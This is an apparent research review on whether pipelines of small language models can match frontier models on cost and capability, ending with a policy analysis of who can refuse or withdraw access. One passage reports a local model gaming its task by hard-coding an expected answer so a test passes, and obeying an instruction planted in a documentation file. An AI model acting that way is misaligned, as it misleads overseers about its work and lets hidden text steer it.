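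This is good evidence that a small specialist can match a frontier model at one narrow job. The test had 10,000 held-out examples, and Airbnb doesn't depend on selling the classifier. The scoring slightly favoured the small model. It returns a probability, so Gibson and Elmalaha could report its F1 at the best possible cut-off, while most of the commercial models gave only a yes or no. But the job is a single yes-or-no decision with plenty of past examples, and the engineers recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that are rare or change from week to week.

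### Delegent: a frontier model with small helpers

Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested small models as helpers inside a complete agent. Delegent is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A frontier model plans the work, changes the code and gives the final answer, while a small model does most of the reading, searching and testing.

1. The frontier model writes a brief. It might ask where a program loads its modules and which tests cover that code.
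2. Claude Code starts a subagent, a separate loop with an empty record and access to the same files. A relay program sends all of this loop's calls to the small model.
3. The small model searches, reads and runs tests, then writes a report. The instructions ask for at most 150 words.
4. The report enters the frontier model's record, but the files and test output that the small model read do not.

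For search questions, the report also quotes its evidence, and a program checks whether each quotation appears in the cited document.

The main experiments used GPT-6.1-Sol as the frontier model, with two helpers that had no extra training. Qwen3.8-27B needs a workstation processor. MiniCPM5-2B fits on a laptop, so it is the only one that is small by the usual hardware definition. The table shows costs as the frontier model provider's charges, divided by its charges when GPT-6.1-Sol did all the work.

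| Test | Tasks | Solved by frontier model alone | Solved with 27B helper | Solved with 2B helper | Frontier cost with 27B helper | Frontier cost with 2B helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 44% | 53% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 75 | 63 | 63 | 62 | 37% | 44% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 50 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 33% | 34% |
| Search questions | 694 | 663 | 663 | – | 41% | – |

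The larger helper cut the frontier model's bill by 67% on DeepSWE and 59% on the search questions. The smaller helper, with 2 billion parameters, cut it by 66% on DeepSWE. A sample of 50 tasks is too small to rule out a modest loss of quality, but the totals over all 175 programming tasks were also almost identical, at 138 for the frontier model alone, 138 with the larger helper and 139 with the smaller one.

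These percentages leave out the cost of running the helper. At one provider's prices, the 27-billion-parameter helper added about 10 cents per DeepSWE task, which brought the total to 38% of the $2.11 that a task had cost without delegation. On the shorter tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the total was 57% of the original cost. Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38 and roughly doubled the time for short tasks.

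The helpers could not have replaced the frontier model. The larger helper solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks on its own, and the smaller one solved none of them. Delegent therefore supports the claim about cost, but not the claim that small models together are as competent as a frontier model.

### Why the savings come from reading

Because an agent's model rereads its whole record at every step, the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads a total of 5.05 million tokens over 100 steps, but 1.28 million, about a quarter as many, over 50 steps.

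Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the results of processing text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 per million tokens of cached input and $10 per million tokens of output. At these prices, the 50-step agent's input costs about 22 cents and the 100-step agent's about 70 cents. Even with caching, rereading accounts for 50 of those 70 cents, because a long task rereads so many tokens.

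Similarly, Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, found that cache writes and reads made up 97% of the billable tokens in one run of an agent that plans software work. Ward counted output tokens the same as new input, though providers usually charge several times more for output. If output costs five times as much, as it does with GPT-6.1-Sol, the cache's share is still more than 90%.

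In Delegent, frontier model calls per DeepSWE task fell from 176 to 47 with the larger helper. That helper made about 24 code searches per task, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. Without the helper, each of these actions would have added text to a frontier model's record, and rereading that text would have added to the cost of every later step.

The search results also fit this explanation. One set of documents was stored as ordinary files, so the frontier model could use a command that returned only the matching lines, and delegation cut the cost to 63% of what it was without a helper. The other set could be reached only through a search engine that returned whole documents, and delegation cut the cost to between 25% and 31%. Delegation also saved more on longer tasks. Programming tasks that took the frontier model fewer than 25 calls alone cost about 60%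 as much with a helper, and 11% of them cost more. Tasks that took more than 200 calls cost about a quarter as much.

### How much of the saving needs a small model

Claude Code starts subagents by default, but they normally run on an expensive model too. Delegent runs them on a different model and instructs the frontier model to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself and stop keeping a task list. Gu and Lin tested the model change and the new instructions separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks.

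| Subagents run on | Delegent's instructions | Tasks solved | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| 27B helper | No | 28 | 55% |
| 2B helper | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27B helper | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2B helper | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Better instructions alone, without a small model, cut the bill by 40%. Replacing the subagents then cut it by another 27 percentage points, so about three-fifths of the total saving came from the instructions and two-fifths from the replacement.

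The fourth row is also a fairer baseline for quality than the first. Given the same instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 34 tasks with its own subagents and 29 or 30 with small helpers. The difference could be chance, but it makes the claim of "no loss in task performance" less certain than the main results suggest. The helper still looks worthwhile on cost, since even with the 27-billion-parameter model priced at market rates, each solved task cost about a quarter less than with GPT-6.1-Sol's own subagents.

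The instructions mattered most for the weaker helper, a 2-billion-parameter model. Without them, the frontier model delegated work that the helper couldn't do, and the system solved seven fewer tasks than GPT-6.1-Sol alone.

Savings were smaller with Claude Opus 5.5, where adding small helpers cut the cost to 69% of the original. Opus plans before it acts and took 18 turns per task by itself, compared with 84 for GPT-6.1-Sol. A frontier model that needs fewer turns leaves less cost for helpers to cut, so future models could reduce Delegent's advantage even if small models keep improving.

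### Two case reports

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by the technical publisher O'Reilly in December 2026, describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because the same prompt can cause different models to fail in different ways. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks at three budget levels and reports matching a frontier model for 7% of its cost, counting the full cost of running the models.

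That figure excludes developer time. A bank that spent $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month, so it would need almost eleven months to recover $10,000 spent on developing the instructions. A new model could make the work obsolete before then. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides one, but a bank may learn about a mistake only when a customer complains.

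*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a personal system with three tiers. A frontier model plans and reviews, a rented open model reads long documents, and a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop machine carries out changes that Mane has already specified. Most of the money goes to the first two models, although the local model processes most of the tokens.

The local model came close to a frontier model at applying a change that Mane had written down, but it was bad at checking its own work. Mane gave it a task in which the correct outcome was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. In a separate experiment, it followed an instruction planted in a documentation file 16 times out of 20. Mane did not report how a frontier model did in either experiment, so the failures may not be specific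 to small models.

Mane recommends dividing steps into "judgment" and "labor". A step counts as judgment and should go to the frontier model if nobody can write a check for it before it runs. This rule is easy to apply to a failing test, but some steps only look mechanical. Updating a setting to match another file, for example, may require deciding which of the two values is correct. A cheap model may pick one confidently, and every later step will rely on it.

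Using the local model still saves money when the frontier model reviews its work, because a finished change is much shorter than the material needed to produce it. If the frontier model had to read everything the local model had read, v in the formula would approach 1 and the saving would disappear.

Mane's local model writes code to a specification, while Delegent leaves code changes to the frontier model. Gu and Lin also cite a study of programming teams in which cheap models were worth using as planners but not as implementers, the opposite of Mane's arrangement. Mane's account covers one person's work and gives no total saving or success rate, so it can't establish which division is better, though it is useful as a list of faults to test for.

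### Results from companies that sell the tools

Commercial agents already use small models for narrow steps. Claude Code by default sends some minor calls to Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models. Charlie Labs, which sells a programming agent, switched to a smaller model for the step that identifies which code repository a request is about. The cost per call fell by roughly 90%, but the company did not show that the whole routing process became faster.

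Salesforce made a larger change to Agentforce, its product for building customer-service and sales agents. According to Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models*, the product once ran entirely on one rented model. Specialist models now classify requests, look for attacks, rank search results, screen outputs and judge answers, while a frontier model still does the main reasoning. The classifier, which Salesforce fine-tuned from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model. Salesforce also reports that accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%. It does not say how much money it saved.

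Other vendors report large savings from routing within an agent. Khalil's *Route by what subtask the agent is doing* describes an experimental LiteLLM router that switches models by subtask, such as reading files or editing code. It matched Claude Opus 5 on part of SWE-bench Verified at 46% lower cost. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, routed calls between NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Claude Opus 4.8. This cut the cost by 74% and kept 93% of Opus's accuracy.

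Whether routing is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. If Opus costs $1 per task, routing saves $74 over 100 tasks and causes at most seven more failures, so it saves money overall unless each additional failure costs more than about $10. Ten dollars buys only a few minutes of a skilled engineer's time, so routing could easily cost more overall if someone has to find and repair the failures.

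How the models share the work also affects quality. Splunk's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing* compares two ways of combining a small local model with a frontier model. When the two exchanged messages over several turns, the frontier cost fell to a thirtieth, but quality fell to 87% of the frontier model's. When the frontier model broke the problem into focused subtasks, quality reached 97.9% and the cost fell by a factor of 5.7. The small model had trouble following multi-step instructions over a long context, which the second arrangement didn't require it to do.

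*How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing*, by an engineer at Arize, another vendor, describes a daily job that looks for a critical bug and proposes a fix. Each run cost about $100 on Claude Opus 5, and $15 to $20 with Kimi K3 Max as the lead model, cheaper models in support and Opus available for advice. The team kept accepting the proposed fixes, but the engineer found the quality of the two setups hard to compare.

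All these companies sell agents or software for building, routing or monitoring them, so they have reason to publish their successes. Their figures are credible examples of what a well-chosen change can save, but weak evidence of the average result.

vLLM is widely used open-source software for running language models. Its developers' *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a router that can coordinate several models while the user appears to call just one. The simplest pattern is a cascade. In other patterns, several models answer in parallel and another combines their answers, or a planner assigns roles to workers.

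The team says this kind of collaboration can beat frontier models, but it is reporting on its own product. It also describes the collaboration as "benchmark-shaped", so results on known benchmarks may not hold for a mix of ordinary requests. The patterns work with models of any size, and a panel that includes frontier models costs more than a single call.

### What deployed agents run on

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best survey of agents in use, found few that relied on small specialist models. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the frontier models of the time, and 14 of the 20 did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

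The teams' reasons weaken Belcak and colleagues' case for small models. Many of the agents assist highly paid staff, such as doctors and senior engineers, and the cost of running a frontier model was negligible compared with their salaries. Fine-tuning took a lot of work, and teams had to repeat it whenever they changed the underlying model. The exceptions had the strongest reasons to run their own models. One had a high volume of infrastructure maintenance and already owned the processors, and others faced rules against sharing sensitive data.

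The survey also found that 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. Only 22 respondents answered this question, so the figure represents about 13 systems and is weak evidence for dividing the work. Saving money was only one motive. Some teams in the interviews combined a language model with a speech or chemistry model, and one kept an old model running because a newer one broke its agent.

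Structured workflows were much more common than small models. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of steps in advance, and 68% of surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Small specialists should do best under these conditions, yet most teams still used frontier models. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and prices and models have changed since, so the exact shares may not hold today.

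Usage data cover more systems but in less detail. Closed models handled about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter over the year that *State of AI* covers. More than half of the tokens that went to open models were for role-play, and only 15 to 20% were for programming. So the growth of open models on the service is weak evidence that they were taking over agents' routine work.

*The Misunderstood Small Model Market* questions whether small models are in decline, because OpenRouter can't count models that people run themselves. Delegent is a good example of the usage missing from OpenRouter's data. No commercial service offers MiniCPM5-2B, so if an agent used it for a hundred calls per task, the data would show only a customer buying fewer tokens from frontier models.

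Some firms have cut costs by switching to large open models rather than dividing tasks among small specialists. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarises an October 2026 talk in which David Abitbol of the digital bank Revolut described such a switch. Revolut runs the open model GLM 5.3 on 56 data-centre processors for about 2,000 engineers, and keeps frontier services for exceptions. It spends around a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI. The switch also made the bank somewhat less dependent on frontier developers, but few organisations could afford the hardware or the staff to tune it.

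Cheaper general models also weaken the financial case for a pipeline. French-Owen (2026) reports in *Small Models Have Arrived* that having models build a personalised news site cost about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models and about 10 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap commercial model. A developer who can save that much by switching to a cheaper general model has less reason to build and maintain several specialists. French-Owen still used the most capable models for almost all programming.

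### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried routing on a far larger scale in ChatGPT. After GPT-5's release, a router sent some questions to a slower reasoning model and the rest to a fast one. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed this switching for people on the free and cheapest paid plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select a reasoning model themselves if they wanted one.

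ChatGPT's model router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but it also reduced the number of daily users, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). Many people preferred a quick answer to a better one. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

OpenAI replaced the router with its cheapest model of that series, so this was not a retreat from small models. The change does show that a router can choose the more accurate model and still displease users by making them wait, which accuracy tests don't measure. Delegent's longer running times could cause the same problem in interactive work, though two-thirds of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues could take minutes or longer to respond.

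It is hard to find published accounts of firms that built a pipeline of small specialists and then abandoned it. This is only weak evidence that such pipelines succeed, because companies seldom publicize failed projects and a pipeline can get worse without anyone noticing. Mane warns that after an update or a change in settings, a local model's work may decline slightly without producing any errors. The only sign is that reviewers send more of it back, and a team that doesn't track this may go on reporting the savings.

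## Measurements of capability reaching small models

Small models and frontier models have both improved since most of the experiments described so far, so how long small models take to match an earlier frontier model is a separate question from whether they ever catch the current one. If small models always trailed the frontier by nine months, they would match today's frontier models in nine months but still be behind the newest ones.

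### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that when training becomes cheaper, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). They adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A student could then afford the 2017 result, but a company with $1,000 to spend could train something better.

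Pilz and colleagues therefore expect abilities to spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead, especially because those spenders keep raising their budgets. The main exception is tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget could improve them by almost nothing.

Some jobs, such as copying a price from an invoice or Airbnb's yes-or-no check, have a performance ceiling, so a small specialist can catch up with frontier models on them and not fall behind again. Planning an unfamiliar job has no obvious ceiling, so small models could match the frontier on most steps of a task and still do worse on the whole task.

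### How quickly the necessary size has fallen

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured how large a model has to be to reach a given score, using data on more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six benchmarks, including GPQA, then found the 25th percentile of size among the models that beat a given average. For an average of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year.

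This is strong evidence of a trend, but 35% is a modest score, and the best model on the leaderboard reached only 52%. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the figures end well before the paper's date of January 2026. Since every uploaded model counts, the size could have fallen partly because people uploaded many variants of one good small model. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests without making them more useful.

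### The lag on one graphics card

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best model that fits on one gaming graphics card trails the frontier. It first calculated the largest model a card can hold when each parameter takes up about half a byte. The limit was 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It then fitted one line to the scores of the best models within that limit and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

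| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

Most of the models behind these figures have more than 10 billion parameters, but Epoch AI's data also allow a rough check on a smaller one. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, that scored 61% on GPQA. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached about that level only eight months earlier. By the time DeepSeek's model came out, though, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, 23 percentage points higher.

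Agents probably face a longer lag than the table suggests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also assumes that the model handles only 8,000 tokens at a time. Working data for those tokens take up 6.6 of the card's roughly 30 gigabytes. At 20,000 tokens they take up about 15 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits shrinks from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. An agent's record is often longer than 20,000 tokens, although some techniques store it more compactly.

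Scattered figures from 2026 suggest that the lag has stayed in the same range. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the index, found that open models below 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off, matched frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. The investor Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, which also served as Delegent's larger helper, scores 52 on the index. That is one point more than GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 roughly equals GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. If both comparisons used the same version of the index, a model that fits on one card was at most nine months behind the frontier in early December.

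Nearly all of this improvement comes from better models rather than better hardware. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on the same expensive laptop, which has 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024, that was a model with 70 billion parameters and an index score of 10. Two years later, it was a model with 27 billion parameters and a score of 46.

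However, models with equal index scores can differ in ability. BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families that matched GPT-5's score on the index. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and deducts points for false answers, they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. A pipeline with a search tool can look up some of the missing facts, but only if the orchestrator detects that it needs them.

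### Will the advantage of large models shrink?

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage unless performance has a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are approaching one, so cheap models will come close to the best. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. According to the formula they use, a model trained with C arithmetic operations has a loss of

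L = 1.7 + 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵.

No amount of computation removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks as C grows, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every new model with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold each year. For both, hardware does 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make the same computation 2.8 times as effective. The first developer's effective computation therefore grows about fourfold a year and the second's fourteenfold. The table shows the part of the loss above 1.7, calculated with their formula.

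| Years since the start | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then closes, even though the second developer is by then spending far more. This result doesn't depend much on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of up to about fourfold a year, and even that rate would only bring the peak forward to 2.8 years.

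The model predicts that being behind will matter less, even though the lag in time never stops growing. After ten years, the developer with the fixed budget is where the other developer was after about five.

Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only run models. They assume that a fixed price per token buys an effectively nine times larger model each year, so eventually a user on that budget can run the best model there is.

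They raise several objections to their own argument. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and computer-generated training data can teach skills that aren't in that text, and the 1.7 may be a poor guide to those skills. A tiny difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on skills such as correct arithmetic. And in a contest, a slight advantage may be enough to win nearly every time.

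Long tasks weaken the argument further. When Gundlach and colleagues apply the compounding formula to tasks of several steps, the leaders' advantage lasts longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* also points to a shortage of public data. Developers could train models to program using public code, but the leading models are moving into longer and more specialised work, such as law and health care, where the necessary material isn't on the public web. The article predicts large gaps in these areas.

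Results from 2026 are mixed on whether open models are catching up with frontier models. Epoch AI used its own index of many benchmarks to compare frontier models with the best open model of any size on each day from January to late May. It measured the lag as the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better than that open model. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test, compared with three from 2023 to October 2025. The gap in ability was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But on the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag fell from almost 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026.

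The evidence on smaller models is just as divided. A 2025 Epoch AI study found that LM Arena ratings rose by 125 points a year for models that fit on one graphics card and by 80 for frontier models, which suggests that the smaller models are catching up. Gundlach and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro scores converged among models sold at a fixed price, but the gap seemed constant or growing when they compared models by number of parameters. None of this evidence directly tests what a developer with $1,000 can achieve, since the companies that make the best open models have been raising their budgets too. For now, the prediction that the advantage will shrink is plausible for tests with a maximum score but unproven for open-ended work.

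### Agent tasks, short and long

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, tested how well small models handle increasingly difficult agent tasks. They wrote 30 tasks at six levels, all using the same eight simple tools and a small made-up database, and ran 16 open models and GPT-5 on them. The second column of the table shows the best score at each level among models with at most 8 billion parameters.

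| Level | Best model up to 8B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 92% | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| Choosing what to do from a result | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| Combining sources that conflict | 36% | 32% | 42% |
| Planning 8 to 12 calls under lasting constraints | 16% | 0% | 10% |
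| Average | 63% | 60% | 60% |

A pipeline that sent each level to its best small model would thus have matched GPT-5, which was a frontier model eight months earlier. This comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, because the best models were chosen using the same results on which they were scored, and a real router would have to recognise the level of each task. GPT-5 also lost points at the first level on only one task, where it paraphrased a text in words the grading program did not recognise. Still, the results are good evidence that small models can handle the short, structured calls that make up much of an agent's work.

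Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that frontier models keep an advantage in long-range planning, but their data support this only in comparison with Gemma. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored higher than GPT-5 at the last level, though the difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that none of these models could plan reliably. Telling a model to plan first, then act, then submit its answer lowered the scores of all four models on which they tried it, and Ministral's score fell by 33 percentage points.

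Twelve tool calls is a short task for a general agent in late 2026, and the differences between models get larger as tasks grow. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents increasing amounts of material to work through. With 8,000 tokens, leading open models did about as well as frontier models. Frontier models began to do better at around 32,000 tokens, and with the longest material they were two to three times as accurate. The open models tested, such as Kimi K2, were far too large to run on a graphics card.

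METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 could complete software tasks about as long as frontier models had managed in late 2024. GLM-5.2 was only about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but it did much worse on a benchmark of very long tasks. According to the newsletter writer Floyd, it scored 13, up from 1 for the previous version but half the leader's score. Even large open models therefore seem to lag further behind on long tasks. METR's regular series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, follows public frontier models, so small models have no comparable record of progress on long tasks.

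Many tests that appear to measure performance on long tasks may not do so. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examined collections of command-line tasks. The researchers told agents their turn limit and looked for the smallest limit that sufficed. Of the computer-generated tasks that a model could solve at all, 94% needed three turns or fewer, because the agent could write most of its commands without first reading any results. A small model could do well on such tasks without being able to carry out a long one.

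Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks in which each stage depends on what the agent found in the one before. Successful runs took a median of 45 turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an average stage 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74% of the time. Over six stages, their success rates were 47% and 16%, almost exactly what the compounding formula predicts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 40% of the tasks overall, close to Sonnet's 47%. The Hugging Face list includes an earlier Flash model among those that run on its 128-gigabyte laptop. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest frontier models, so the gap to the frontier was probably larger than these results show.

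### From an agent's logs to a set of specialists

All these figures describe single models. A pipeline might spread an ability sooner, because its builder doesn't have to wait for a small model that is good at everything. Suppose a frontier agent learns to handle a company's supplier orders in March. The company logs a thousand calls per week for each step of the job, has 10,000 examples of each by mid-May, and fine-tunes a specialist for each. It could run the job on its own hardware by the summer, perhaps half a year before any general small model could do it. If the company published its method or its specialists, other firms could skip most of the work.

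Huang and colleagues measured the first part of this route by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the stages passed in 1,272 runs by the six models they had tested. Its score rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on a related test. Qwen3-8B gained very little of the stronger agents' ability to complete whole tasks, since GPT-5.5 had scored 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Sakana AI's comparison.

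Larger models seem to learn more from long examples. *KLong* (2026) describes a 106-billion-parameter model trained for very long tasks. The model scored 11% higher than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on PaperBench, a test of reproducing published AI research. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), extending the training examples from about 59,000 to 85,000 tokens improved results on long tasks. Agents-A1, with 35 billion parameters, is the best sign that such training can work in a model that fits on a good laptop.

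Small models learn narrow steps from an agent's logs far more easily than they learn broad ability. NVIDIA's router, for instance, learned its job from 761 examples. The ease of learning narrow steps is the strongest reason to think that pipelines could speed the spread of capability, since each specialist needs to learn only one. But the specialists don't gain the agent's ability to work out an unfamiliar job, which limits what spreads.

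The later parts of the route remain mostly unmeasured. Research groups publish recipes, including those for small orchestrators, but none of the studies here measures how soon others reproduce them or how well the results hold up. Ready-made parts also seem scarce. Interconnects describes small, cheap open models for repetitive agent subtasks as missing from the market, although several companies building agents have asked for them. No study has yet compared a complete set of such specialists with the agent whose logs trained them.

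Copying an ability also differs from using it on a large scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, count distillation among the causes of AI proliferation, but point out that running a downloaded model at scale still requires specialised hardware that most people can't afford. A gaming card can run a pipeline for one office, but not for a company serving a million customers.

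### What an all-small pipeline has to work with today

If the 2025 lag still holds, a graphics card in December 2026 can run a model that matches the benchmark scores of a frontier model from between December 2025 and June 2026. A few months can make a large difference at the frontier. METR roughly estimates that the length of software tasks the best models can complete grew about fivefold in the half-year between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A pipeline six months behind on question-and-answer tests could therefore be limited to much shorter tasks than a current general agent.

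The lag estimates are also for a single model using the whole card. At about half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, so two of them would leave almost no room on a 32-gigabyte card for the record of the task. The owner of a pipeline can use several smaller models, which are further behind, or load the larger ones in turn, which is slow. One model can also play every role, with a different prompt or a small set of added parameters for each skill, as Interconnects suggests. This saves memory, but the orchestrator is then no better at planning than the shared model.

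A pipeline made only of small models is therefore most promising for jobs that a frontier agent could do a year ago, that recur often enough to produce good logs, and whose steps someone has already worked out. For a long and unfamiliar task, a current frontier model would still be the better choice.

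## Policy analysis of oversight when ability lies in a combination of models

Governments and AI companies can control a frontier model because people use it through its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order led the company to disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says earlier American export controls on AI had covered chips but not models.

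When the ability lies in a combination of models, several companies may each control part of it, or perhaps nobody controls it.

### Who can refuse, record or withdraw

Control over a combination of models depends mainly on where the models run. The table applies this reasoning to the three designs. The analysis is based on how the designs work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

| Design | Who can refuse a request | Who can record it | Who can withdraw access |
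|---|---|---|---|
| All-small pipeline with downloaded models | The person running it | The person running it | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Small orchestrator over frontier models | Each provider, for the calls it receives | Each provider, for its part of the task | Each provider, for its own model |
| Frontier-led system | The lead model's provider | The lead provider, for most of the task | The lead provider |

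Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the file that contains its parameters, the developer can't recall them. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can undo this. A cloud company can close the account of someone who runs a pipeline on rented servers, and a website can block the pipeline's searches, but neither can stop a pipeline that uses only its owner's files and hardware. For such a pipeline, the last dependable point of control is the decision to release the weights.

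When a small orchestrator calls frontier models, each provider can still refuse a call, close an account or keep records. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. But a record is less useful if it covers only a fragment of the task. In the invoice example, the drafting model's provider would receive four facts and an instruction to write an order, so it could not tell whether the order made sense. A provider might similarly accept parts of a harmful task when it would have refused the whole.

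How much of a task each provider sees depends on the system. With plain Fugu, the chosen worker's provider receives the user's query. With Fugu-Ultra, it receives only a subtask, but it may still learn a good deal about a long job because workers can read the record of earlier plans. Sakana AI, which runs the orchestrator, receives every request and could refuse or record it. If someone runs Orchestrator-8B on their own machine, no company receives every request.

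In a frontier-led system, the lead provider receives the request, the plan and the final answer, but may not receive everything in between. Delegent's small helper, for example, reads the files and sends the frontier model only a short report. That is usually enough for the provider to judge the purpose of a task, but not to check whether the report is accurate. If the provider withdrew access, Delegent's helpers would still run but could do little of the long programming work by themselves.

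### Fugu and export controls

Sakana AI launched Fugu while the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, and advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Next Web (2026) describes Fugu as a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that passes work to other companies' models. Sakana AI's announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, argues that the models in the pool are swappable, so Fugu can use others if one provider restricts access.

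The claim was true of the June order. Fugu didn't use either banned model, and Claude Opus 4.8, which it did use, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. But the claim is false of export controls in general, because the three workers named in Sakana AI's technical report (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all come from American companies.

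Restrictions soon reached a second company. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared, at the government's request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models four days later and those on GPT-5.6 by 8 July.

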